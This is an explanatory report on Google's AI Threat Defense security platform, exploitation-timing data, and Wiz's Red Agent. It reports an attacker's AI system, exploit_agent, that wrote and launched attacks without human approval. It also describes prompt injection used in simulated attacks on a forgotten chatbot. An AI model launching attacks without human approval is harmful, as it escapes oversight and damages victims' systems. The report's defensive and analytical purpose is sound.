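# Google AI Threat Defense: how it finds, ranks and patches software vulnerabilities

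## What Google announced, and what customers can use

Google AI Threat Defense is a security platform that Google Cloud sells to companies. It searches a company's code and cloud systems for flaws, works out which ones an attacker could exploit, drafts and tests repairs, and monitors running systems for attacks. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer and president of its security products, announced it on May 27, 2026, though much of the press coverage is dated May 28. Google built the platform mostly from existing parts, combining its Gemini language models with the cloud security firm Wiz, a code-repairing agent named CodeMender, and Mandiant, which investigates break-ins and tracks the people behind them.

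The argument for the product is based on speed. In *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary*, deSouza (2026) wrote that attacks that used to take weeks now take hours or days because criminals use AI to look for weaknesses, and that security teams working by hand cannot keep up. deSouza also contrasted the platform with competitors that, by this account, give customers a huge, unsorted list of alerts and leave the repairs to them.

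### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose an online shop uses the same invoicing program as thousands of other shops. A customer logs in and opens invoice 1041, whose web address ends in 1041. The program checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs. Any customer who logs in and changes the last digit to 2 can read a stranger's name, address and order.

That missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. A script that steps through the numbers and saves every invoice is an *exploit*. A researcher who only wants to show that the flaw is real would write a *proof-of-concept exploit*, such as a script that opens a single invoice belonging to a second test account.

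If thieves learn of the flaw before the program's maker has a fix, it is a *zero-day*. Once the flaw is public, it will usually have a *CVE*, a numbered entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The maker's fix is a *patch*, in this case perhaps one line of code that checks whether the logged-in customer owns the invoice. Any shop that has not installed the patch stays exposed, and attackers can now compare the old and new versions of the program to see exactly what changed. Researchers call a flaw at this stage an *n-day*, according to *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* in Hindustan Times. A patch can also cause a *regression*, which means it breaks something that used to work. For example, the shop's accountants might no longer be able to open customers' invoices after the update.

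The shop may first hear of the problem from a scanner, a program that searches code or live systems for weaknesses. Each suspected flaw it reports is a *finding*. A finding that turns out to be wrong is a *false positive*, and somebody has to spend time ruling it out. For example, the scanner might also flag the page for delivery notes because the ownership check seems to be missing, when the check is in another file.

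An *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to reach a goal, can do some of that work. Here it would open the delivery-note code, follow it into the second file, start a copy of the shop on an isolated test machine, and try to read another customer's note. When access was denied, it would drop the finding.

### Where the four components came from

Gemini, Google's family of large language models, reads and writes code. deSouza says the platform also includes "other frontier models", meaning the most capable models from any company. Customers access the models through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud's service for building and running agents.

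Wiz was the expensive part. Google (2025) announced on March 18, 2025 that it had agreed to buy the New York company for $32 billion in cash. Competition authorities then took a year over the deal. The United States and the European Commission both cleared it without conditions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised Google on antitrust. The purchase closed on March 11, 2026, eleven weeks before deSouza's announcement. (Some coverage puts the acquisition itself in March 2025, which is the date of the agreement.)

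Wiz's software connects to a company's cloud accounts and maps what the company runs there, who has access to it and where the weaknesses are. When it completed its purchase of Wiz, Google (2026) promised that Wiz would keep its brand and continue to work with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, so a company can use the Wiz part of the platform without moving its systems to Google.

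Wiz also brought three agents of its own. The Red Agent simulates attacks, the Green Agent plans fixes, and the Blue Agent investigates alerts.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, introduced CodeMender in October 2025 as a research project. During that phase, large open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes that CodeMender produced under human oversight, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google began giving outsiders access at its I/O conference in May 2026, days before it launched AI Threat Defense. The Arabic-language technology site البوابة التقنية reported in *جوجل تنافس أنثروبيك بأداة ذكاء اصطناعي جديدة لاكتشاف الثغرات* (2026) that Google opened CodeMender's programming interface to selected groups of experts.

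Google bought Mandiant in 2022, as Help Net Security noted in *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster*. Mandiant mostly contributes experience. It supplies response plans, including advice on handling a surge of critical flaws and retiring old products safely.

### The four stages

Google divides the work into four stages, which deSouza described as based on the company's own practice:

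1. *Prepare*: Wiz maps the systems that an outsider could reach, and its Red Agent tests by simulated attack which of them an intruder could actually get into, so that the company can close off what does not need to be open.
2. *Scan and prioritize*: cheaper AI models look broadly across the company's systems, more powerful ones examine the riskiest applications in depth, and Wiz adds information about the live environment to show which findings matter.
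3. *Remediate*: the Green Agent traces a flaw to the right code and the responsible developer, and CodeMender then writes and tests a patch, a division of labor that Google Cloud sets out in its e-book *AI Threat Defense*.
4. *Monitor*: agents from Wiz and from Google Security Operations, Google's product for the staff who watch a company's networks for intruders, look for attacks in progress and help people respond.

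Google's marketing often describes AI Threat Defense as "autonomous". The repair stage is only partly autonomous, because a developer reviews each CodeMender patch before it enters the codebase.

### What existed in May

Much of the platform was on sale at launch, though the announcement uses the present tense almost throughout, which could make all of it seem finished. In April, Wiz had listed its Blue Agent as generally available, its Green Agent as in public preview and its Red Agent as just launching. Google Cloud uses "generally available" for products it considers ready for production use, and "preview" for products that customers can try while Google is still finishing them. Google Security Operations and Mandiant's services were older. Accenture, Deloitte, Netenrich, PwC and TENEX.AI were also in place at launch to install and run the platform for customers.

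In May, an ordinary customer could map exposed systems, simulate attacks on them and investigate alerts, but could not yet use CodeMender, the component behind Google's main selling point, the finished fix. Customer testing was still to come when deSouza wrote that the Agent Platform was where "customers will be testing CodeMender". Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* describes CodeMender as the platform's primary code security agent, which does the deep reading of source code as well as the repairs.

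### The preview, from July to November

CodeMender entered public preview on July 21, 2026. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), customers could use it by itself on the Agent Platform or as a component of AI Threat Defense. A separate version with a security-tuned Gemini model went only to a small set of governments and trusted partners. For the ordinary version, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) contain two conflicting entries for July 21, one announcing the preview without conditions and the other restricting it to "select customers". Constellation Research, in *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, reported that the preview was open to customers of the Agent Platform, which fits the first entry better.

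These customers got a program that developers install and run by typing commands. One command looks for flaws, another tries to confirm that they are real, and a third writes a fix. Developers can also import findings from another company's scanner for CodeMender to work on.

The connection to Wiz was less complete. In AI Threat Defense, Wiz is supposed to select the applications that need attention, then direct CodeMender to scan and repair them. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel marked the scanning feature "coming soon", but described the repair feature, in which the Green Agent directs CodeMender to write patches, as if it already worked. Poireault listed the Green Agent's direct control of repairs as still to come. On either account, Wiz could not yet pick out a risky application and start a CodeMender scan of its code in July, so customers had to start the scan another way. Poireault also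 listed identity management, audit logs and controls over where data is stored as planned features, which large companies often require before they adopt a tool widely.

Google has since taken the CodeMender program from version 0.4.0 on August 18 to version 0.23.0 on November 19, changing its default model from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash and then to 3.8 Flash. Since late September, developers have been able to scan only a proposed change and the files next to it, without rescanning the whole codebase. Other updates fixed flaws in the preview. Until November 10, for example, a scan that lacked permission to open a folder could report zero findings there, which a reader might mistake for a clean result.

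Constellation Research reported in July that Google would charge for CodeMender by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes, once the product left preview. By November, Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* already explained how customers could look up their billed tokens, although the product was still in preview.

### Where things stood going into December

On November 5, Help Net Security reported in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* that CodeMender, the part of AI Threat Defense that writes patches, remained in preview. Google still called it a preview on November 23, six months after the announcement, when it added support for another model. Customers could use it, but the release notes up to that date do not mention a move to general availability.

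It is less clear whether the scans started by Wiz are available yet. Help Net Security described a new Wiz feature, also in preview, that examines source code for weaknesses and relates them to Wiz's map of the customer's systems. A team can then use the Green Agent and CodeMender to fix them. This is close to what Google promised in July, but Help Net Security did not name CodeMender as the scanner, and Wiz may be using a different one. The Agent Platform's release notes do not resolve the question because they do not cover Wiz's own products.

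The evidence is clearer on support for other companies' models. From the start, Google's deSouza argued that no single model catches everything and that customers should run several. When the preview opened, however, The Stack pointed out in *Google joins AI vulnerability fight with code fixing agent* that the supposedly "model-agnostic" CodeMender ran only on Gemini. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised support for third-party frontier models "later this year".

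By mid-November customers could choose among ten models in CodeMender, all of them versions of Gemini and three of them open only to approved organizations. Google added two more Gemini models on November 19 and 23. It had until the end of December to keep its promise, and the same Agent Platform already offered several candidates: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, xAI's Grok 4.7, and models from Meta and DeepSeek.

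Customers can therefore run a rival's model on their own code on Google's platform. Since September, verified organizations have also been able to use certain Claude models there for defensive security work with some of the usual restrictions lifted. But they have to use these models outside CodeMender, without the prompts, tools and control logic that DeepMind built around CodeMender's model. In November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* again described AI Threat Defense as combining "Gemini and other frontier models", which could be true of the platform as a whole but was not yet true of CodeMender.

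## How quickly attackers now exploit flaws

Attackers now exploit some flaws within days of publication, as Google claims. But they never exploit most flaws, and they first exploit many of the others months or years later. In April, the month before Google announced AI Threat Defense, deSouza (2026) wrote in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that the window between disclosure and exploitation "has already largely vanished". deSouza made little allowance for the flaws that attackers exploit late or never.

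### Time to exploit and time to patch

*Time to exploit* is the number of days from the release of a patch, or the publication of the flaw, to the first known attack that uses the flaw. *Time to patch* is the number of days an organization takes to install a patch after its release.

Suppose the maker of the invoicing program releases its patch on March 2 and publishes the CVE the same day. Thieves compare the old and new versions and start stealing invoices on March 6, so the time to exploit is four days. The online shop installs the patch on April 14, so its time to patch is 43 days. That is also the median in Verizon's latest annual report on data breaches, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). For the 39 days from March 6 to April 14, thieves have a working exploit and the shop has no patch.

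Time to exploit can also be negative. If the thieves had found the flaw and started on February 23, the time to exploit would be minus seven days, and even a shop that installed the patch on March 2 would have been open to attack for a week. Installing patches faster cannot prevent attacks that begin before the patch exists, so defenders have to find the flaw first.

### Two measurements of speed

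*M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report on the break-ins that Google's Mandiant investigates, puts the average time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. On average, attackers now start exploiting a flaw before there is a patch to install. AI probably does not explain much of this change. The average was already below zero in 2024, and Mandiant wrote in the report that it did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

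VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, separately examined 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The median time from CVE publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The breakdown below comes from the longer edition of the report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026).

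| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The second row gives Google's argument some support. In six months, attackers began to exploit almost as many flaws in the first month after publication as they had in all of 2025. But the share they exploited by the day of publication fell, which roughly offset that increase. Garrity counted about 200 newly published flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. The table also shows that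 30% of the flaws had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attacker use them.

Mandiant's average of minus seven days and VulnCheck's median of 80 days can both be correct. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch and VulnCheck from the publication of the CVE, and a few extreme cases can shift an average far more than a median. VulnCheck's list also includes many flaws that were years old. Even a modest number of those would raise an average well above zero, so Mandiant presumably used a narrower set of flaws.

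### What Google counted in 2026

Both measurements leave out the flaws that nobody has exploited, which are nearly all of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the company's team that tracks hackers, measured this share in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a study dated September 30, 2026. GTIG took disclosure and exploitation data from January 2025 to August 2026, rated the flaws on its own risk scale, and identified those that AI had probably discovered.

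The number of software flaws disclosed each month more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Even so, it saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

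Most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that already have a public fix. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). By subtraction, n-days rose from roughly 2.5 a month to 7. GTIG suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyze patches and announcements than to search for new flaws. VulnCheck's figures for the first month after publication are consistent with this.

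August was different, with 22 zero-days, but it is too early to call that a trend. GTIG warned that exploited flaws number only in the tens each month, so one hacking campaign or one company's batch of disclosures can shift the total, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

Attackers also chose more serious flaws. In the first eight months of 2026, they exploited 75 flaws that GTIG rates as high-risk, up from 28 in all of 2025. GTIG uses that rating when an exploit would directly harm the target's security, work reliably and face no major obstacle, study co-author Kelli Vanderlee told The Record (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

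AI seems to find a different mix of flaws from other methods. Half of the flaws that GTIG attributed to AI let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine (remote code execution), compared with 26% of other flaws. GTIG rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium-risk and 39% as low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others, which leaves about 3% of each group in the higher categories.

GTIG thinks this is mainly because researchers point their agents at critical systems, so it does not necessarily mean that AI is better at finding serious flaws. GTIG also misses many AI discoveries, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often repair their own services without requesting a CVE. In VulnCheck's data, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

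### Attacks that took days or hours

GTIG's example of a fast attack involved a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software that let attackers run commands without logging in. An AI research agent from Hacktron discovered the flaw. GTIG saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days.

In late August 2026, two flaws became public in PaperCut, which offices use to manage printers. Security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day, as Hindustan Times reported from the Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report on AI threats. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker was hitting hundreds of organizations, and had probably used AI to build the exploit and choose targets.

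GTIG also found a server on which an AI system, exploit_agent, compared website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them without human approval. GTIG had not seen attackers automate the whole sequence before. The same report describes the limits of such tools. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, people posted hundreds of exploits that did not work, most of them probably written with AI.

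Some of the shortest reported times measure how long the attackers' own work took, not how soon they exploited a flaw after it became public, so they are not comparable with Mandiant's or VulnCheck's figures, which are in days. The FBI found that some attackers using ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. In another case, attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

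### The exploit of May 11

The most famous example of AI-assisted hacking from 2026 is a zero-day exploit, and many people have exaggerated it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 11, 2026) reported that criminals had planned to attack many organizations at once through a popular open-source system administration tool. Their exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, the second check a user must pass after entering a password.

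GTIG had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, because the script contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini.

The exploit was limited because an attacker still needed a valid username and password. The criminals had also made errors that probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). GTIG worked with the tool's maker to get the flaw fixed and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

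GTIG concluded that an AI model helped with the exploit, but it did not say how much of the work people did. Some later retellings go further and describe the exploit as built entirely with AI. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* also credited the discovery to Big Sleep, Google's flaw-finding agent, and said without qualification that Google had stopped the attack. GTIG's account does neither, and it doesn't say how long the criminals' work took. The case is therefore evidence that AI can help criminals find zero-days, but not that it makes them faster.

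### More findings than fixes

Defenders have gained at least as much ability to find flaws as attackers have. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. By May, Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings.

By the time of VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, Garrity could trace only 126 of the findings to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. Anthropic's public ledger still had its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings were past the company's own disclosure deadline. Garrity concluded that people had overhyped AI's effect on security and that, for now, the strongest models were more likely to help defenders than attackers. That judgment came before August's jump in zero-days, the PaperCut campaign and the discovery of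 exploit_agent.

Mythos Preview's 23,019 findings have led to only 126 CVEs partly because some are probably false positives, and partly because researchers normally give a program's maker time to write a fix before they publish. The number of real flaws it found is therefore probably somewhere between the two figures. Mythos Preview greatly increased the number of suspected flaws waiting for someone to check and repair them, but its 126 CVEs account for little of the doubling in monthly disclosures, which rose by more than 5,000 between January and August.

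Google built its sales argument on that backlog. According to Constellation Research, Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, told analysts in July that finding a flaw now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. Constellation's report gives no source or sample for the range, so it is unclear which companies or kinds of flaw it covers.

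In the invoicing example, suppose a researcher told the program's maker about the flaw on January 12. The maker would then have taken 49 days to release the March 2 patch. CodeMender is meant to shorten that period, which comes before the shop's 43-day delay in installing the patch. Those 49 days matter more if AI makes a thief more likely to find the same flaw before the patch is released.

### Break-ins that faster repairs would not stop

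Faster patching does not stop attackers who get in without exploiting a flaw. Exploits were the most common route in 2025, starting 32% of the break-ins for which Mandiant could identify the way in. The rest began in other ways, including voice phishing (11%), access that another group had already gained (10%) and stolen credentials (9%). Attackers can also combine routes, as with the May 11 exploit, which required a password.

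Verizon's figures are more favorable to Google. Exploited flaws began 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share for abused credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Security Point Break (2026) noted that part of that fall came from Verizon moving pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, into its own category. The data end in October 2025, well before Mythos Preview.

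Even when a break-in starts with a flaw, the victim often cannot repair the code. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. Customers have to wait for the maker's patch and then install it. CodeMender could shorten the wait only if the maker used it. For the older flaws in VulnCheck's table, a patch had often been available for years, but victims had not installed it.

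The statistics are also a poor guide to software that a company writes for itself. Mandiant's "exploit" category and VulnCheck's list both cover flaws with CVEs, which in-house programs rarely receive. Attackers also usually have no public patch to study for these programs, so the rapid exploitation of n-days is a weak reason to scan them. A better reason is that an attacker with a capable model might find a flaw before the company does.

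GTIG's November report strengthens the objection. The break-ins it describes still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, according to Hindustan Times, though AI let attackers exploit those weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. In April, deSouza himself advised companies to go well beyond repairing code by keeping a current inventory of their systems, limiting what an intruder can reach from any one of them, and agreeing in advance on how to handle an emergency patch.

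## Mapping exposed systems and testing them with simulated attacks

Two of the measures deSouza recommended, keeping an inventory and limiting what an intruder can reach, belong to *Prepare*, the first stage of AI Threat Defense.

### What Wiz connects to and records

A customer first connects Wiz to its cloud accounts. Wiz supports Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Linode. It also connects to Microsoft 365, to GitHub, GitLab and other services that store source code, and to VMware, which many companies use to run virtual machines in their own data centers.

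Customers can get most of the map without installing anything on their machines. Wiz reads settings through each cloud's programming interfaces, according to Stanford University IT's *Wiz*, a page for the university's cloud account managers. Wiz also analyzes the contents of virtual machines' disks. The industry calls this "agentless" scanning, using "agent" in its older sense of a small program on each machine. An optional sensor shows what programs do while they run.

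Wiz uses these connections to list applications, virtual machines, databases and code repositories. It checks whether the public can reach each one and whether each handles input from strangers, according to Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI*. It also looks for application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, including undocumented ones. It records what each identity (an account or role used by a person or program) may do and which data it can open. By November the map also covered customers' own AI agents and their permissions, Help Net Security reported.

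Wiz stores all this in the Security Graph. Each machine, account or database is a node, and each relationship between two of them, such as "can reach" or "may read", is a connection. In *The World is a graph*, Luttwak and Bebee describe a search that customers can run for unpatched machines that are open to the internet and hold an unencrypted key to a more privileged machine. A list of flaws cannot support this search because it does not record which other machines each one gives access to. Other companies also use security graphs, and Microsoft describes them in much the same terms.

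Cloud providers have different names for similar things, so Wiz translates them into common types. Amazon's S3 buckets, Azure's Blob Storage containers and Google's storage buckets all become "Bucket" in ServiceNow's *Supported Wiz types*, a list of the records that ServiceNow's IT management software can import from Wiz. The list is long for Amazon and Azure, but for Oracle it has little beyond virtual machines, firewall rules, and the regions and compartments that contain them. Wiz may map more than ServiceNow imports, but a company that relies on a smaller cloud should check which of its services appear in Wiz's graph.

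### How minor weaknesses form an attack path

An *attack path* is a chain of connections that an attacker could follow from something they can already reach to something they want. Suppose the online shop set up a server to test a new invoicing page and never switched it off. The graph might then contain the path internet → test server → backup account → storage bucket.

| Connection | Weakness | Why it looks minor by itself |
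|---|---|---|
| Internet → test server | Anyone can reach the server, which runs an outdated program with a known flaw | The server holds no customer data |
| Test server → backup account | Programs on the server can act as the account that makes nightly backups | Nobody can use the account from outside |
| Backup account → storage bucket | The account can read every bucket, including one with copies of all invoices | The bucket is not public |

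An attacker could use the flaw to take over the server, act as the backup account and copy every invoice. Wiz calls this kind of mix of weaknesses a "toxic combination". The shop can break the path at any of the three connections. For example, it could switch off the server or narrow the account's permissions, neither of which requires a patch.

Permissions seem to create this kind of risk much more often than careless storage does. Wiz's *A Framework for AI Threat Readiness* reports that 2% of organizations had internet-exposed software on a machine that also held sensitive data, while 19% had it on a machine with permission to access sensitive systems elsewhere. In 6%, the machine had a path to administrator rights, so a single flaw could give an attacker control of the whole environment. Wiz gives no sample size, and it counted exposed software whether or not it had a known flaw.

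### What the Red Agent does

An attack path on the map may not work in practice, perhaps because the exposed application rejects anyone who isn't logged in. The Red Agent tests whether the path works by attacking the company's web applications and APIs from outside. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Wiz (2026) listed the agent as generally available.

The agent starts with the inventory, so it has information a real attacker would have to discover. Wiz co-founder Yinon Costica argued in Computer Weekly's *Wiz founder* that this is the defenders' main advantage, because the same AI model produces very different results depending on what people tell it about the target. The agent also reads the code a website sends to visitors' browsers, which often refers to APIs the company has forgotten.

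It then works out what each API is supposed to do, tries requests the API should refuse, and uses each refusal to choose its next attempt. In one case from Wiz's *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series*, the agent needed 96 rounds over three scans to get past an application's check on web addresses and reach login details and source code. It also looks for passwords and keys that companies left in public, and tests whether they still work and what they open.

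For each flaw it confirms, the agent reports proof and the steps to reproduce it. Wiz links the report to the Security Graph so staff can see which machines and data an attacker could reach through the flaw, rank it against others and ask the Green Agent for a fix. During the public preview, the Red Agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude Opus models, according to Wiz's *Red Agent and Claude Opus*. Google's platform therefore already used a rival's model for simulated attacks, though not in CodeMender.

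### Google's example of a forgotten chatbot

Google Cloud illustrates this stage with an invented example. A developer builds a prototype chatbot and runs it on Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting applications. To make testing easier, the developer lets anyone use it without logging in and connects it to a temporary storage bucket that holds a copy of real users' data. The developer then forgets to delete the prototype.

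1. The Red Agent discovers the prototype's new web address and flags it as open to the internet.
2. It talks to the chatbot and learns that the chatbot is connected to an API.
3. It simulates several attacks, including prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a language model disregard its instructions.
4. It finds a weakness and determines that an attacker could get from the chatbot into the bucket.
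5. It sends the result to the Security Graph, which marks the problem as critical.
6. The company shuts the prototype down, which Google says can happen within minutes.

This works even if the bucket is not public, because the chatbot can already read it. The company also has to carry out the last step itself, so "within minutes" holds only if somebody sees the warning and has the authority to act on it.

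Wiz has described a similar real case on Amazon's cloud. A company had accidentally put a chatbot, built largely by prompting an AI, on the internet. The server accepted made-up login tokens, and when the Red Agent asked the chatbot for personal data, it supplied real names and addresses. The graph connected the chatbot's public address to an Amazon virtual machine, the role that machine used, and the database behind it.

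### Why scanning code is not enough

Most of the danger in Google's example comes from settings. A scan of the chatbot's source code might reveal that it is vulnerable to prompt injection, but the code alone may not show that strangers can use the chatbot or that the bucket contains real data. The security team would also have to know the prototype existed before it could scan the code.

An attacker used permissions in this way in October 2026. Customers of Qubole, a data-processing service, had created roles in their AWS accounts that trusted Qubole's account. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reported that between October 14 and 26, an attacker with credentials from Qubole's account used those roles to enter several customers' systems, collect passwords and keys, and read stored files. The attacker did not need a flaw in the customers' code, because the roles worked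 as the customers had set them up.

The Qubole case is a reason to map permissions, but it does not show that Wiz's map prevents such attacks. Sentra, another security company, noticed the activity among its own customers and alerted Wiz. A simulated attack from the open internet would probably also have missed the route, because the route depended on Qubole's credentials.

Closing off a system also helps when no patch exists. Wiz advises companies to keep sensitive systems off the internet "regardless of patch status" and to isolate those they cannot patch. This is one of the few defenses against attacks that begin before a patch is released, because an attacker on the internet cannot directly exploit a program they cannot reach. Some systems have to stay online, however. The shop can switch off its test server, but its customers still need the invoicing page while the program's maker writes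 a fix.

The map also helps a company decide which code to scan in depth. Wiz can check which repositories produce software that is running. Google Cloud recommends starting with code that is publicly accessible, needs high privileges, handles very sensitive data and uses a language such as C, in which small memory errors can let an attacker take over a program. It also suggests asking first whether an old component could be retired.

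### What the Red Agent has found

Nearly all the performance figures come from Wiz. During the preview, Wiz counted more than 10,000 critical risks that an outsider could exploit without logging in. Of the organizations that switched the agent on, 70% learned of a new high-severity or critical flaw, and 35% had their first confirmed critical flaw within an hour. The 10,000 would not include the shop's invoicing flaw, because exploiting it requires a customer account.

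Wiz reported more than 17,000 unique findings in one month of data from about 1,000 customer environments. Over 5,500 were high-severity or critical, an average of five or six per environment. Broken access control, which includes mistakes like the missing check on invoices, accounted for 54% of all findings. Many of these mistakes are in an application's code, so the Red Agent's work partly overlaps with code scanning.

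Wiz has also advertised more than 3,000 high-severity and critical risks a week, or about 13,000 a month, which is more than twice the monthly count of unique risks. The figures may cover different periods, or the weekly one may count a flaw again each time the agent finds it. In the same post, Wiz wrote that the agent now produces "0 false positives", but did not explain how many findings people had checked or how. Wiz has not published an estimate of how many flaws the agent misses, which customers would need to know before treating a clean result as reassuring.

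One discovery has better outside evidence. On June 23, 2026, the Red Agent found a critical flaw in the automation attached to one of the data company Snowflake's public code repositories, according to *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). The flaw had been live for five days, and GitHub's own security scan had missed it. Wiz reported it through Snowflake's disclosure program. Snowflake fixed it the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used it.

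Wiz also got another detail wrong. It first announced that GitHub's AI had written the flawed code, but that claim was discredited within about eight hours, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*. Wiz (2026) then clarified that the AI had checked the change and missed the flaw, and that it was unclear whether AI had helped write the change. The correction does not affect the discovery of the flaw.

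### Where the method breaks

**Missing systems.** Wiz cannot draw a path through a system that is missing from its graph. Its search from the internet can find some forgotten websites, but not an internal server in an account that nobody connected to Wiz. Wiz extended the graph to on-premises systems and to business software such as Microsoft 365 only during the year before August 2026. Coverage of developers' own computers was still in private preview that month, although Wiz had documented several attack campaigns that began on such machines and used stolen credentials to reach companies' cloud systems.

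Wiz's Service Catalog groups machines and databases into services, such as a billing system, and customers can assign an owner to each service. If the owner has changed jobs, a warning may go to someone who cannot act on it. Forgotten prototypes are especially likely to have this problem. Wiz recommends tracking the share of exposed systems that have a known owner, but some of those ownership records may be out of date.

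**Tests on live systems.** Wiz describes the Red Agent's attacks as safe and runs them on live customer systems. AWS is more cautious about its competing product, AWS Security Agent. It advises customers to test copies of their systems that contain no live customer data, because a test on a live system could change or delete data, slow or interrupt a service, or trigger their emergency procedures. In the Snowflake case, the Red Agent reached real data in an internal project-tracking system, and Wiz later deleted that data from its own records.

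Testing only on copies would avoid most of that danger, but it would miss Google's forgotten chatbot, because no one would have known to copy it. AWS also warns that an AI agent's results can vary between runs and suggests running several tests, though each additional run on a live system adds to the risk of disruption.

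## Scanning code with several models, and what it costs

Repeating a test is safer on source code than on a live system, because reading a file cannot interrupt a service or delete a customer's data. But money and staff time limit how much testing a company can do. In *Scan and prioritize*, the second stage of AI Threat Defense, a company saves both by scanning all its code cheaply and studying only the riskiest code in depth.

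### Baseline scans and deep scans

Baseline scans run continuously in developers' code editors and in the automated pipeline that builds and tests the code. According to Google Cloud, they catch common coding errors, passwords left in the code and third-party components with known flaws. Deep AI scans look for what baseline scans miss, such as mistakes in complicated business rules and minor flaws that an attacker could chain together.

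Help Net Security reported that, at launch, Google described both kinds of scan as work for AI models. Google Cloud's technical guide instead assigns deep scans to CodeMender and baseline scans to Wiz Code, whose methods include older techniques such as checking code against rules for known mistakes. A customer who follows the guide may therefore use language models much less for baseline scans than the launch description suggests.

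### Choosing code for a deep scan

Google Cloud gives four criteria for ranking repositories, where developers store a program's code: public accessibility, a memory-unsafe language such as C, high privileges and sensitive data. Code counts as publicly accessible if outsiders can get the source code or a copy of the finished program, not if they can only use the program online. Google Cloud reasons that AI can now work out how a finished program functions without its source code, so keeping the source code secret no longer protects software that a company distributes.

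Suppose the online shop has three repositories of its own.

| Criterion | Label-printing program | Checkout service | Staff lunch menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can get a copy | Yes, sellers download it | No, it runs only on the shop's servers | No |
| Memory-unsafe language | Yes, C++ | No, Java | No, Python |
| High privileges | Yes, administrator rights on sellers' computers | Yes, it can charge and refund cards | No |
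| Highly sensitive data | Yes, customers' home addresses | Yes, payment details | No |

Google Cloud recommends deep scans for code that meets all four criteria. The label-printing program does, so it should get a deep scan. The lunch menu meets none, so baseline scans are enough. The checkout service doesn't meet all four, but it should still get a deep scan because anyone on the internet can send requests to it, and a missing check like the one in the invoicing program can occur in any language.

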